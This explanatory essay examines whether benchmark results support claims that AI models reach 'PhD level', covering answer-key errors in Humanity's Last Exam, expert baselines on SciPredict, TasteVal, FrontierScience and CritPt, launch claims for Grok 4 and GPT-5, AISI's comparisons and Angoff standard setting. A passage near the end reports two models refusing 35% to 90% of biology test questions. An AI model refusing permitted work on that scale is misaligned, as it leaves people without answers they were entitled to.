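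At any of these error rates, even a perfect expert would score below 90%. *HLE-Verified* changed 26% of the test's questions, but some changes only tidied up notation, so a perfect expert would still have earned some marks on the original versions. The models' scores on the original versions were between 17% and 40% of their scores on the corrected ones. If a perfect expert also earned between 17% and 40% of the marks on the original versions, their total score on the test would be between 78% and 84%.

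Experts could sometimes match the key on faulty questions, which is the best defence of the 90%. On the metal fatigue problem, an expert who chose ten million cycles would be marked correct. If every faulty question had two equally good answers, a perfect expert would match the key on half of them and score about 92% at an error rate of 15.4%. But most of the faults seem to be worse. In the five subjects where Zhai and colleagues made repairs, simply incorrect answers made up roughly 70% to 97% of all faults in the answers. To average 90%, ordinary experts would also have to perform nearly as well as a perfect one on questions chosen for their difficulty.

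The same limit applies to models, so their scores also understate their accuracy. If a model scores 54.8% on a test where 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, and it never matches a wrong key, it has correctly answered about 65% of the questions whose keys are right. An expert who was right on 80% of those questions would score 67.7%, 13 points more than the model. That lead is much smaller than the 35 points the Live Science figure implies, and it depends on the assumed 80%. An expert who was right on 60% would score lower than the model.

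### One person or many specialists

The human score in the Live Science article is for experts "in their respective domains", so it describes many people, each answering only the questions in their own field. No single person could do that well on the whole exam.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Assume that a specialist gets 80% of the questions in her own field and 5% of the others, and that 1% of the exam is in her field. All three values are assumptions. The 5% is roughly the score from blind guessing. The 80% is generous, given the errors in the key. Her expected score on the whole exam is

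0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.75%.

This amounts to 20 correct answers from the 25 questions in her field and about 124 from the other 2,475 by guessing. A group of such specialists, each answering only the questions in their own field, would score 80%.

| Who takes the exam | Assumptions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist, all questions | 80% on 25 questions, 5% on 2,475 | 5.75% |
| One mathematician, all questions | 80% on 50 questions, 20% on 975 others in mathematics, 5% on 1,475 | 12.4% |
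| Many specialists, each on their own questions | 80% on 2,500 questions | 80% |

A mathematician would have an advantage, because mathematics makes up 41% of the exam and some knowledge carries over from one area to another. But she would still score only about 12%, even under fairly favourable assumptions. Even Tung Nguyen, who contributed 73 of the public questions, would score less than 8% if he answered all of those correctly and 5% of the others. OpenAI's o1 scored about the same at launch.

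These estimates assume that people answer from memory. With a web browser and plenty of time, a capable person would do better outside her own field. The novices in the biology study had up to four hours per question, but even at one hour per question, all of Humanity's Last Exam would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The leading model scored 54.8%, which is more than nine times the imaginary specialist's score and 25 points below the pool's. Both comparisons use the same assumptions about what experts know. Whether models have overtaken "human experts" on Humanity's Last Exam or remain far behind therefore depends on whether the term means one expert or a separate expert for every subject.

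Two independent specialists could answer each question in a random sample of 200 from the full 2,500. This would measure the pool's score with a standard error of about three and a half points, which is precise enough to tell 60% from 90%. If each answer took an hour and specialists charged $100 an hour, their fees would come to $40,000, or 8% of the $500,000 that the organisers set aside for prizes. Finding suitable specialists would be harder than paying them, because the sample might include a question on the tendons of hummingbirds and another on how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew.

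## Newer science tests with and without expert scores

Some newer science tests have a measured expert score, which Humanity's Last Exam lacks. Experts did badly on these tests' questions, which other experts had written. On SciPredict, a test about the results of real experiments, people answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and some AI models did slightly better. Two other well-known tests, OpenAI's FrontierScience and the physics test CritPt, have no expert score. SciPredict's low human score makes it hard to guess what theirs would be.

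### People and models on SciPredict

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built *SciPredict* from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the tested models to have learned the results in training. Each of the 405 questions describes what the researchers set up and measured, and asks what happened. One physics question, for instance, describes an apparatus that cools rubidium atoms and emits them in a continuous beam. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, 32% ask for a written answer, and 28% ask for a number, which has to fall within a range that experts set. Building the test took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

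People who hadn't written the questions provided the human baseline. About three quarters held doctorates, and most of the others had master's degrees. The published percentages for degrees, fields and countries are consistent with a group of 39 people, with 19 in biology, 13 in chemistry and 7 in physics. The scores by field are also consistent with only one person answering each question.

| Field | Human score | Counts that fit |
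|---|---|---|
| Biology | 23.15% | 47 of 203 |
| Physics | 26.00% | 26 of 100 |
| Chemistry | 8.82% | 9 of 102 |
| All | about 20% | 82 of 405 |

If this is right, each person answered about ten questions, and the overall human score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. The best model's lead over people is about six points, or twice the standard error of the difference, and some of that lead may be luck because the model is the best of 15. Sehwag and colleagues write in one place that the models are roughly on par with experts, which is the safer description, and in another that some models exceed them.

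Neither people nor models did much better than chance. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would score 10% to 13%, if each multiple-choice question has one right option. The people who answered the chemistry questions scored slightly less than that. Chemistry may have fewer multiple-choice questions than the other fields, or more with several right options, but these people clearly couldn't predict how most of the experiments would turn out.

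Sehwag and colleagues write that they matched people to the test's 33 subfields so that everyone answered questions within their area of active research, but their table of assignments suggests a looser match. It lists zoology among the fields of the people assigned to particle physics and quantum physics, and educational technology among those for catalysis and polymer chemistry. Some of these may be labelling mistakes or people with two specialties. But a zoologist isn't an in-field expert on particle physics, and seven physicists can hardly be specialists in all nine physics subfields.

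### Virologists on practical questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model's results on several tests of this kind. For the human scores in that report, each expert answered only a subset of questions chosen to suit their expertise, so the experts' score should be higher than a typical virologist would get on the full test.

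The virologists' average score on the questions picked for them is usually quoted as about 22%.

A model's score may also cover different questions from the experts'. In the same part of the report, the model's developers warn that a result on text-only questions doesn't represent the complete test, which also includes questions with images. If the experts' average includes image questions and the model's score doesn't, a gap between the two could come from the images alone.

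### Why experts score low on other experts' questions

The most likely reason for the low scores on SciPredict is that nobody can predict the results of many of its experiments without running them. People rated each question from 1 (impossible to answer without doing the experiment) to 5 (very feasible). They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of those they rated highest. The models also rated the questions, but they answered about 20% correctly whatever rating they gave.

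Suppose for simplicity that every question is at one of these two extremes. An average of 20% then means that a fifth of the questions are predictable:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%.

If the makers had chosen experiments so that half the questions were predictable, the same people would have scored 42.5%. The human score therefore depends heavily on the choice of experiments, as well as on what the experts know.

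Weak incentives could also produce low scores, since people who don't care about a test answer carelessly. But careless people couldn't have told which of their answers were right. They might have tried hard only on the questions that looked answerable, which would produce the same pattern in their own scores. However, the models also did better on the questions people had rated feasible, and people's effort can't have affected the models, so the ratings must reflect something about the questions.

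Faulty answer keys can't explain most of it either. People matched the key on about 80% of the questions they thought most predictable, so at most about a fifth of the key's answers to those questions can be wrong, unless people often chose the same wrong answers. Each SciPredict question is also about the result of one particular experiment, so if the question writer copied that result correctly, the key is right even if nobody can repeat the experiment.

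An expert's narrow specialty affects scores on some tests, including GPQA. On SciPredict, loosely matching experts to questions probably lowered human scores somewhat, but physics had the fewest specialists and the highest human score. Models also scored lowest in chemistry on average, which suggests that the chemistry questions were harder for both people and models.

In virology, tacit knowledge is a more plausible explanation. Researchers learn much of what they know about troubleshooting at the bench and rarely write it down. A virologist who has worked with one family of viruses for ten years may never have seen a problem that a colleague deals with every week. The colleague could write a fair and correct question about it that most virologists would get wrong. This explanation is limited, though, because language models have never worked at a bench. If they outscore virologists on such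 questions, much of the knowledge must be in print somewhere.

Time would matter more on questions that depend on published information, because people need hours to find information that was in a model's training data. The experts in the study of novices and biology questions had at most half an hour per question. With a day for each, they might have done much better on practical problems. More time to think would help less on SciPredict, where theory often doesn't determine the answer.

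Strict marking also lowers scores, and those biology tests gave no partial credit. On SciPredict, the models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on those that asked for a number. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, nearly every model scored lower on the same experiments, and people probably would too.

Experts can therefore score low on questions that other experts wrote, even if the writers, reviewers and test takers all did their jobs well. So outscoring experts can be a small achievement. A model that scores 26% on SciPredict beats the human baseline, but Sehwag and colleagues consider this far too inaccurate to guide the choice of experiments.

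### How the best attempt raises the bar

SciPredict's human score is an average, but *TasteVal*, the benchmark on choosing and interpreting experiments in AI research, uses the best human attempt at each of its eight tasks. The 24 researchers made 24 attempts in total, an average of three per task. Each model's score is an average over six attempts per task.

The best of several attempts is higher than the average attempt partly because of luck. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts will average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three about 0.85.

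*TasteVal* measures the quality of a model's final result on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.14 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.31), so it beat the best human attempts by a small margin. Opus 4.8 was the first Opus model to reach the human score, with 1.01.

The benchmark's paper notes a large variance in human performance but doesn't give an average. If the average expert attempt scored 0.75 on every task, Opus 4.6, which scored 0.78, would have beaten the average expert two versions before Opus 4.8 matched the best attempts. On that assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.92, would be 23% above "the human score" instead of 8% below it.

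The benchmark's main result uses an even higher human standard. It compares how much computing time a model and the experts need to reach the same result, and gives Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning the model needed less than half the time. The human figure at each level of quality is the least computing time that any human attempt needed, so even on a single task it can combine one researcher's fast start with another's best finish. The 2.3 also comes from an indirect comparison. The authors first compared Opus 5.5 with the earlier Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human units using models they could compare with both.

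Other choices gave the models or people a smaller or less clear advantage. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 proposed experiments per human attempt and 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5, mostly because people hadn't described theirs in enough detail. People's rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, so they were still learning how to write proposals that would pass. Rejections didn't use up their computing time, though. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including pay and computing, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one human attempt, the model could have made 32 attempts and submitted the most promising.

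The same choice of statistic could change the result on SciPredict. The table below shows the pooled score for one, two or three experts per question. The middle column assumes every question is equally hard. The last column uses the earlier example, in which people correctly answer 80% of the predictable fifth of the questions and 5% of the rest.

| Experts per question | All questions equally hard | A fifth of the questions predictable |
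|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 31% |

With only two experts per question, people would score slightly above the best model's 26% even in the last column. Models would also gain from several attempts, so people and models should get the same number of attempts for a fair comparison.

### FrontierScience's missing baseline

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *FrontierScience* that they "did not perform human baselining" and leave it to future work. They explain that the questions come from the contributors' own research, so a human baseline may require asking experts in the same specialty and combining their answers into a consensus. This is a reasonable explanation, and more than most test makers offer. But a consensus of several specialists would probably score higher than a typical specialist, so it would set a higher bar than "a person with a PhD".

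The FrontierScience paper has "Expert-Level Scientific Tasks" in its subtitle, and its abstract calls the Research half of the test "PhD-level". *COMPOSITE-STEM* (2026), which introduces another science benchmark, also uses "PhD-level" in its description of FrontierScience but does not mention that nobody with a PhD has a score on FrontierScience.

The published part of the test has 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research tasks. Forty-two former medallists and national team coaches wrote the Olympiad questions, which are meant to be at least as hard as those of the international science olympiads. The writers together hold 108 medals, but olympiad contestants are normally school pupils. Forty-five scientists wrote the Research tasks. Wang and colleagues call them "PhD scientists", a term they use to include doctoral candidates, although they write in a figure caption that all of them hold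 a PhD.

Each Research task was designed to take at least three to five hours, but the paper reports no timed attempts. At least two other experts reviewed each task, but they saw the solution alongside it, so their reviews produced no human score, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Having two reviewers first try to solve each of the 60 published tasks would have taken 360 to 600 hours at three to five hours per attempt, less than a tenth of the expert time spent building SciPredict. Some reviewers would have had a different specialty from the task's writer, so their scores would also have shown how much specialty matters.

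GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are still far from the maximum on research-style work. This is true whatever people would score, but it doesn't show that models are far behind specialists. The makers also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, so they expect the test to be biased against those models.

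Expert scores on the Research tasks are especially hard to guess because of how the tasks are marked. Each task has a list of specific points worth ten marks in total, and an answer needs at least seven to succeed. One chemistry task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped molecule affects its properties. The marks cover the method of synthesis, the interpretation of several kinds of spectra and the molecule's reactions. A chemist who answered the main question correctly but briefly could fail for omitting these details.

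The cut-off at seven marks can also hide how good an answer is. An expert who earned 6.5 marks on every task would score 0%, while a model that earned ten on a quarter of the tasks and nothing on the rest would score 25%, despite averaging only 2.5 marks. Real experts and models would be less extreme, but a 25% success rate could still reflect many levels of partial knowledge.

An expert score would also need a time limit, because GPT-5.2's score depends on how long it works. Across reasoning effort settings, it scored between 67.5% and 77.1% on the Olympiad questions and between 18% and 25% on the Research tasks.

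Wang and colleagues put the human expert baseline for a different test, GPQA, at 70%. They cite the paper that introduced GPQA, but the experts in that paper scored 65%. The 70% is closer to what OpenAI's own recruits scored on GPQA Diamond.

### CritPt and the junior physicist

Wang and colleagues also describe CritPt as a "PhD-level" physics benchmark. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, however, its makers Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) compare the problems to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give to junior graduate students, who are years away from a PhD.

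More than 50 physicists, from senior PhD students to professors, wrote 71 unpublished problems based on their own research. Each problem took over 40 hours of expert work on average. Zhu and colleagues tried not to select problems that a particular model failed, so such filtering probably explains less of the low scores here than on Humanity's Last Exam. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the 70 private problems, or about four. With web search and the ability to run programs, it solved 12.6%.

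Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are far from solving new research problems at the level of a junior researcher. No junior researcher took the test, and they don't explain why in the main text. The comparison relies on the judgement of the contributors, most of whom agreed that models were far behind human researchers in their fields.

The supervisors' judgement deserves some weight because they regularly see students attempt exercises like these. But they usually see the result after the student has had time to read, use software and correct mistakes. In CritPt, only the final answer counts. The published example is to calculate how reliably a small quantum computer prepares a certain state despite errors in its operations. The answer is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials. An answer with one wrong coefficient gets no credit, whereas a supervisor would notice the error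 and have the student fix it.

GPT-5 failed that example in all five attempts when it couldn't run programs and solved it in four out of five when it could. With web search added, it succeeded only twice. A student with pen and paper might also fail where one with algebra software would succeed.

CritPt's stricter measure would be even harder to apply to people. It counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least four of five independent attempts. This lowers GPT-5's score without tools from 5.7% to 4.3%. A person who has solved a problem once remembers how, so the makers would need five similar students to get five independent attempts at each problem.

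A student in the right subfield would probably solve far more than 5.7% of the problems given a few weeks and a helpful supervisor, but might solve very few in an afternoon.

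## Company claims that a model has reached PhD level

AI companies use "PhD-level" to describe their models as well as the tests. In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted that the company's AI would achieve "PhD-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). That September, OpenAI supported the phrase with a measurement, reporting that o1 had outscored recruited PhD holders on GPQA Diamond. In summer 2025, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI made much broader claims, each describing a new model as PhD-level in every subject. Most of their evidence did not include scores for people with PhDs.

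### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025. On academic questions, Musk said, "Grok 4 is better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions", as quoted by R&D World. He added that the model might sometimes lack common sense and hadn't yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). With those limits, "PhD" refers to what a person with a doctorate knows. It leaves out research, although a doctoral thesis has to contain some.

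The limits on these claims were sometimes dropped. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update* quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 is "better than PhD level at everything". India Weekly reports that he predicted most PhDs would fail where Grok 4 would pass. That prediction is the easiest of his claims to test because it concerns how people would score.

The main evidence was Humanity's Last Exam. Engadget reported that Grok 4 scored around 40% on it and that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, scored over 50%. Heavy runs several copies of the model in parallel, which compare their findings before answering. Seven months later, Live Science gave the best result as 48.4%, which is lower than Heavy's score, so the two figures were probably measured under different conditions.

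Nobody had measured an expert score on the exam, but a single specialist answering all 2,500 questions from memory would probably get less than 10%, and no graduate student has studied all the disciplines. Musk was therefore probably right when he called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students, in all disciplines, simultaneously", at least if "smarter" means scoring higher on this exam.

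"Better than PhD level in every subject" is a different claim, because it compares the model with chemists in chemistry and classicists in classics. An overall score couldn't support that claim even if the experts' scores were known. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a model that correctly answered 70% of the mathematics questions and 19% of the rest would also score 40%.

Musk also claimed perfect SAT scores and near-perfect GRE results in every subject, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Both exams have human scores from very large numbers of people. But American pupils take the SAT to get into university, and graduates take the GRE to get into programmes such as PhDs, so a near-perfect GRE score is what an excellent applicant has before starting a doctorate.

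The mathematical evidence has the same problem. xAI paid Epoch AI to examine Grok 4, but Epoch kept control of what it wrote. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that the model scored 88% on a combination of three competitions for high school pupils, against 85% for the best earlier models. Epoch called some of xAI's launch charts misleading, partly because they included results on two pen-and-paper contests in which the model could run programs. One problem is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count them one by one, but a pupil working by hand has to find a method that avoids this.

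xAI's most notable result was 62% for Grok 4 Heavy on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs. xAI graded the answers itself. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and the company told Epoch that the model reliably solved three of them. Three full solutions make 50%, so about five of its 26 points came from partly correct proofs of the two hardest problems. Epoch's reviewer found a mistake in one of these proofs and said he would be inclined to mark the other more harshly.

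Outside graders, who didn't know which model had written each proof, gave the standard Grok 4 a score of 12% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, or 21% with a better prompt. It never earned more than three of the seven points on a problem. These scores don't refute Musk's claim, since many mathematicians with PhDs would struggle with olympiad problems under time pressure. Nobody gave them the test, so Grok 4's results, good or bad, don't show how it compares with them.

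One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, does have expert scores. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 outperformed leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on GPQA Diamond in tests by Artificial Analysis. But GPQA covers only three sciences, not every subject.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At a briefing the day before, Altman said GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 was the first that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic" (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). In the launch livestream, he promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand" (Value the Markets, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*). IEEE Spectrum quotes him describing a "team of Ph.D.-level experts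 in your pocket", which is a higher standard because a team can have a specialist for each subject.

OpenAI's official announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses "PhD" in a paragraph about making the model less flattering and reducing its use of emojis. OpenAI writes that using the model should feel like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". Both this claim and the one in Altman's briefing are about how a conversation feels. That may be an honest impression, but people can't easily tell a real expert from a plausible one outside the fields they know, and nobody knows every field well enough to judge an expert "in anything".

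OpenAI did publish test results with the announcement.

| Test | What it consists of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | A high school mathematics competition | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real programming tasks | 74.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | Health conversations marked against criteria set by physicians | 46.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) |
| An internal test | Work tasks from over 40 occupations | Comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases |

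GPQA gives the best support for a claim about PhDs. If OpenAI used the Diamond questions, as it had for o1, GPT-5 pro's score of 88.4% is higher than those of both GPQA's validators and the people OpenAI recruited. OpenAI could fairly have said that the model answered hard multiple-choice questions in three sciences better than the PhD holders who had tried them.

However, GPT-5 pro was a version for Pro subscribers. OpenAI also ran its main tests with the model set to high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Ordinary users got a system that set the reasoning time automatically, and a smaller model once they reached their usage limit. A user who consulted the "expert on demand" might therefore have reached a weaker model than the one OpenAI tested.

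The internal test is the only result in the table that compares GPT-5 with people's work, and it doesn't support "an expert in anything". If the model was comparable or better in roughly half the cases, the experts were better in the other half. The count also treats ties as successes for the model. If judges call a share *t* of all comparisons a tie, two equally good workers would each be "comparable or better" in

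*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2

of the cases. With ties in 20% of comparisons, that is 60%. So a result of about half means that GPT-5 was somewhat behind the experts, unless ties were very rare.

The occupations OpenAI names are law, logistics, sales and engineering. Few people in them have a PhD, so even a tie on this test would have shown only that GPT-5 matched experienced professionals. That is arguably more useful than matching people with doctorates, but it is a different claim. In the text of the announcement, OpenAI doesn't state how many experts took part or who judged the work.

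The announcement also reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro's answers to those of the standard reasoning version 67.8% of the time, on more than 1,000 prompts. This is good evidence that the pro version was better than the standard one, but nobody recorded how the experts' own answers would have compared with either.

### Objections to the phrase

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away. Hassabis replied that some competitors called today's systems "PhD intelligences" and that he thought this was "a nonsense", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025).

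He accepted that the systems had some capabilities at PhD level but thought they lacked consistency, because a chatbot could still make simple mistakes in high school mathematics or counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way. This is a good objection to Altman's comparison with stages of education. A chemist who answers 85% of graduate-level questions correctly can almost certainly do school chemistry, because people learn the easier material first. If a model with the same score can still fail at school level, we can infer less from that score about what else it can do.

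Hassabis wants a general intelligence to perform "across the board at the PhD level", which is a higher standard than a PhD because no person performs at that level in every field.

He also said that AI lacked true creativity, since it could perhaps prove a conjecture somebody gave it but not come up with a new one. He suggested giving a system only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing if it could arrive at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. He presented this as a test for AGI, and it suits that purpose better than testing for PhD-level ability, because nearly everyone with a PhD in physics would fail it too. Models have improved since he spoke. GPT-6 Astra has solved two open questions from the Erdős list, although people had posed them.

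Hassabis has a commercial interest in the matter, and he had made a similar claim when he and Sundar Pichai announced that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts on MMLU. That announcement at least named the test, so readers could look up the source of the estimated expert score.

The press overstated Hassabis's objection. Tangermann reported it in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, with the headline claim that OpenAI was lying. In the transcript, Hassabis rejects the phrase without naming a company, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

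Altman had already been quick to say at the August briefing that GPT-5 was not AGI, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025). He and Hassabis therefore agreed that the models weren't generally intelligent but disagreed about whether "PhD-level" implies that they are. In ordinary use, the phrase probably does imply something close to general intelligence, especially when followed by "in anything".

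IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner* quotes PJ Hagerty of IBM, which also sells AI products. Asked about the claim that GPT-5 talks like a PhD-level expert, he answered "It does not". Both the claim and his answer are personal impressions, and only a measurement could settle the disagreement.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, did measure expert scores in chemistry and biology. AISI (2024) gave five language models over 600 private, expert-written questions and compared their answers with those of people who had a PhD or relevant work experience in the subject. The question writers followed GPQA's approach but asked for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The people answering could search the web and had up to an hour per question.

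Two experts answered each question in basic biology, and three answered each one in advanced chemistry and in laboratory automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered some of the questions. Adding questions doesn't make up for having so few experts. If specialists' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the same two people answered every question, their mean would have a standard error of about 7 points (10/√2) as an estimate for specialists in general, even with thousands of questions.

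Most of the five models did about as well as the experts. One gave incomplete or partly correct answers more often, and another was slightly weaker. Results varied by topic. One model beat the experts at suggesting approaches to advanced biology problems. Models asked to write code for laboratory robots sometimes made up function names.

A language model graded the answers. In a check against human graders, it rarely marked an answer correct when they had marked it incorrect (less than 1% of the time). It was less reliable on partly correct answers, where its agreement with human graders was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 between human graders. This matters for the comparison because a busy specialist may write two accurate sentences where a model writes a page, and the grader has to decide whether the short answer is complete.

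By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute had two sets of over 280 questions each. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models exceeded the expert baseline "by up to 60%", which AISI's chart shows for biology. A reader might take this to mean 60 percentage points, but it must be a relative difference. The same chart puts the models of 2022 at 0.4 below the experts, and 40 points below 38% would be a negative score. The best biology score was therefore about

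38% × 1.6 = 61%,

or 23 points above the experts. That is a large lead, and the model still lost nearly 40% of the marks.

The lead was larger on questions about fixing experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology ones, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which would be a little over 80%. AISI also tested troubleshooting from photographs, such as those of bacterial colonies. On three such tasks, experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%, and models first outperformed them in mid-2025.

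These baselines make AISI's claim much better supported than Musk's or Altman's, and the institute doesn't sell a model. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reasonably described the report as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation".

Outsiders can't check those numbers, however, because AISI doesn't name the models, and it keeps the questions private and withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is a good reason, but it is harder to see a security reason for leaving out how many experts took the newer tests. The report doesn't give that number beside the baselines, or state whether the experts again had web access and an hour per question.

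The experts who set the baseline weren't all PhD holders either. AISI also accepted "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. That person may know a lot about regulation but little about why a cell culture died. Including many of them could lower the expert score on laboratory questions, but readers can't tell whether it did without a breakdown.

A heading in AISI's public summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, goes further than AISI's results. It says that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", but the text below it says this only of biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". The summary adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. In an example from the full report, models could find DNA sequences in online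 databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid (a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells), for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between models and biologists. In 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, published results for an unreleased model alongside the scores of specialists, who had often answered only some of the questions. Two of the models it used for comparison, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. A model that refuses 60% of a test and gets half of the rest right scores 20% if refusals count as wrong answers and 50% if they are excluded. If specialists score 35%, the scoring method determines whether the model ranks above or below them.

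## Which comparisons with PhDs follow from a score

The best defence of labels such as "PhD-level" is that ordinary exams also depend on experts' judgement. Medical colleges and school boards rely heavily on it to decide what score counts as competent, and the colleges don't first test a large group of practising doctors. If judgement is good enough for medical exams, it seems odd to demand more before calling a set of chemistry questions PhD-level.

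The comparison is a fair one, but examination bodies do much more than read the questions and agree that they are hard.

### How examiners turn judgement into a pass mark

Examination bodies use procedures called standard setting to decide which score counts as a given level of competence. One of the most common is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in a 1971 book chapter, later reprinted as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984). According to Ricker's *Setting Cut-Scores* (2006), the version in general use today appeared there only in a footnote.

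Each judge imagines 100 candidates who only just deserve to pass and estimates what share of them would answer each question correctly. Adding up one judge's estimates for all the questions gives the score that a barely competent candidate should get. The pass mark is the mean of the judges' totals.

Suppose a university wants to know which score on a five-question test shows the knowledge of someone who has only just earned a PhD in biochemistry. Three professors make these estimates.

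| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Expected number correct | 3.10 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The pass mark is 2.95 out of 5, or 59%, so passing takes three correct answers. A person can therefore get two of the five questions wrong and still be at PhD level on this test.

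The 59% is the score expected of someone who barely deserves the degree, and a typical PhD holder should do better. Ricker notes that examiners can also use the method to set a standard of excellence, by imagining candidates who are only just excellent. "PhD-level" could refer to either standard, and each would require a different score.

### How well judges predict difficulty

The pass mark is only as accurate as the judges' estimates, which researchers have often compared with real results. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998), 26 sixth-grade teachers predicted how their 724 pupils would do on a 50-question science test. Their predictions weren't very accurate, even though they knew the pupils. The predictions were less accurate for borderline pupils, the group whose results judges estimate in the Angoff method, than for the pupils as a whole.

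In *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, Benton (2020) looked at six school mathematics exam papers, each with over 5,000 candidates. Judges had compared the questions in pairs and picked the one they thought harder. The correlation between judged and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57, usually about what a single pupil's answers would give. Five pupils' answers were almost certain to be a better guide than the judges. When Benton split one paper into random halves 100 times, the half that the judges considered harder was easier in 28 cases.

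Other results are more favorable to the judges. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges estimated borderline students' chances of answering each question correctly on two 90-question tests, and were off by an average of 14 percentage points per question. If such errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel out over 90 questions, and a judge's total is typically within about two percentage points of the right one. *Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods in medical education, found good agreement between Angoff judges, although judges who share a mistaken belief will also agree with each other.

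Judges do seem to share a bias. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites evidence from the 1950s and from recent years that judges think easy questions are harder than they are, and hard questions easier. Suppose that 97%, 80%, 55%, 25% and 8% of barely competent biochemists would really answer the five questions correctly. The right pass mark is then 2.65. The professors' 2.95 isn't far off, because their pessimism about questions 1 and 2 partly offsets their optimism about the rest. On a test made up only of questions like 4 and 5, they would be too optimistic about every question. They would expect a score of 35%, and the candidates would get 16.5%.

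Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam consist mostly of hard questions, so guesses of experts' scores on them will probably be too high. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from studies of pupils and students. Specialists may understand their colleagues better than teachers understand eleven-year-olds, but research-level questions are also harder to judge.

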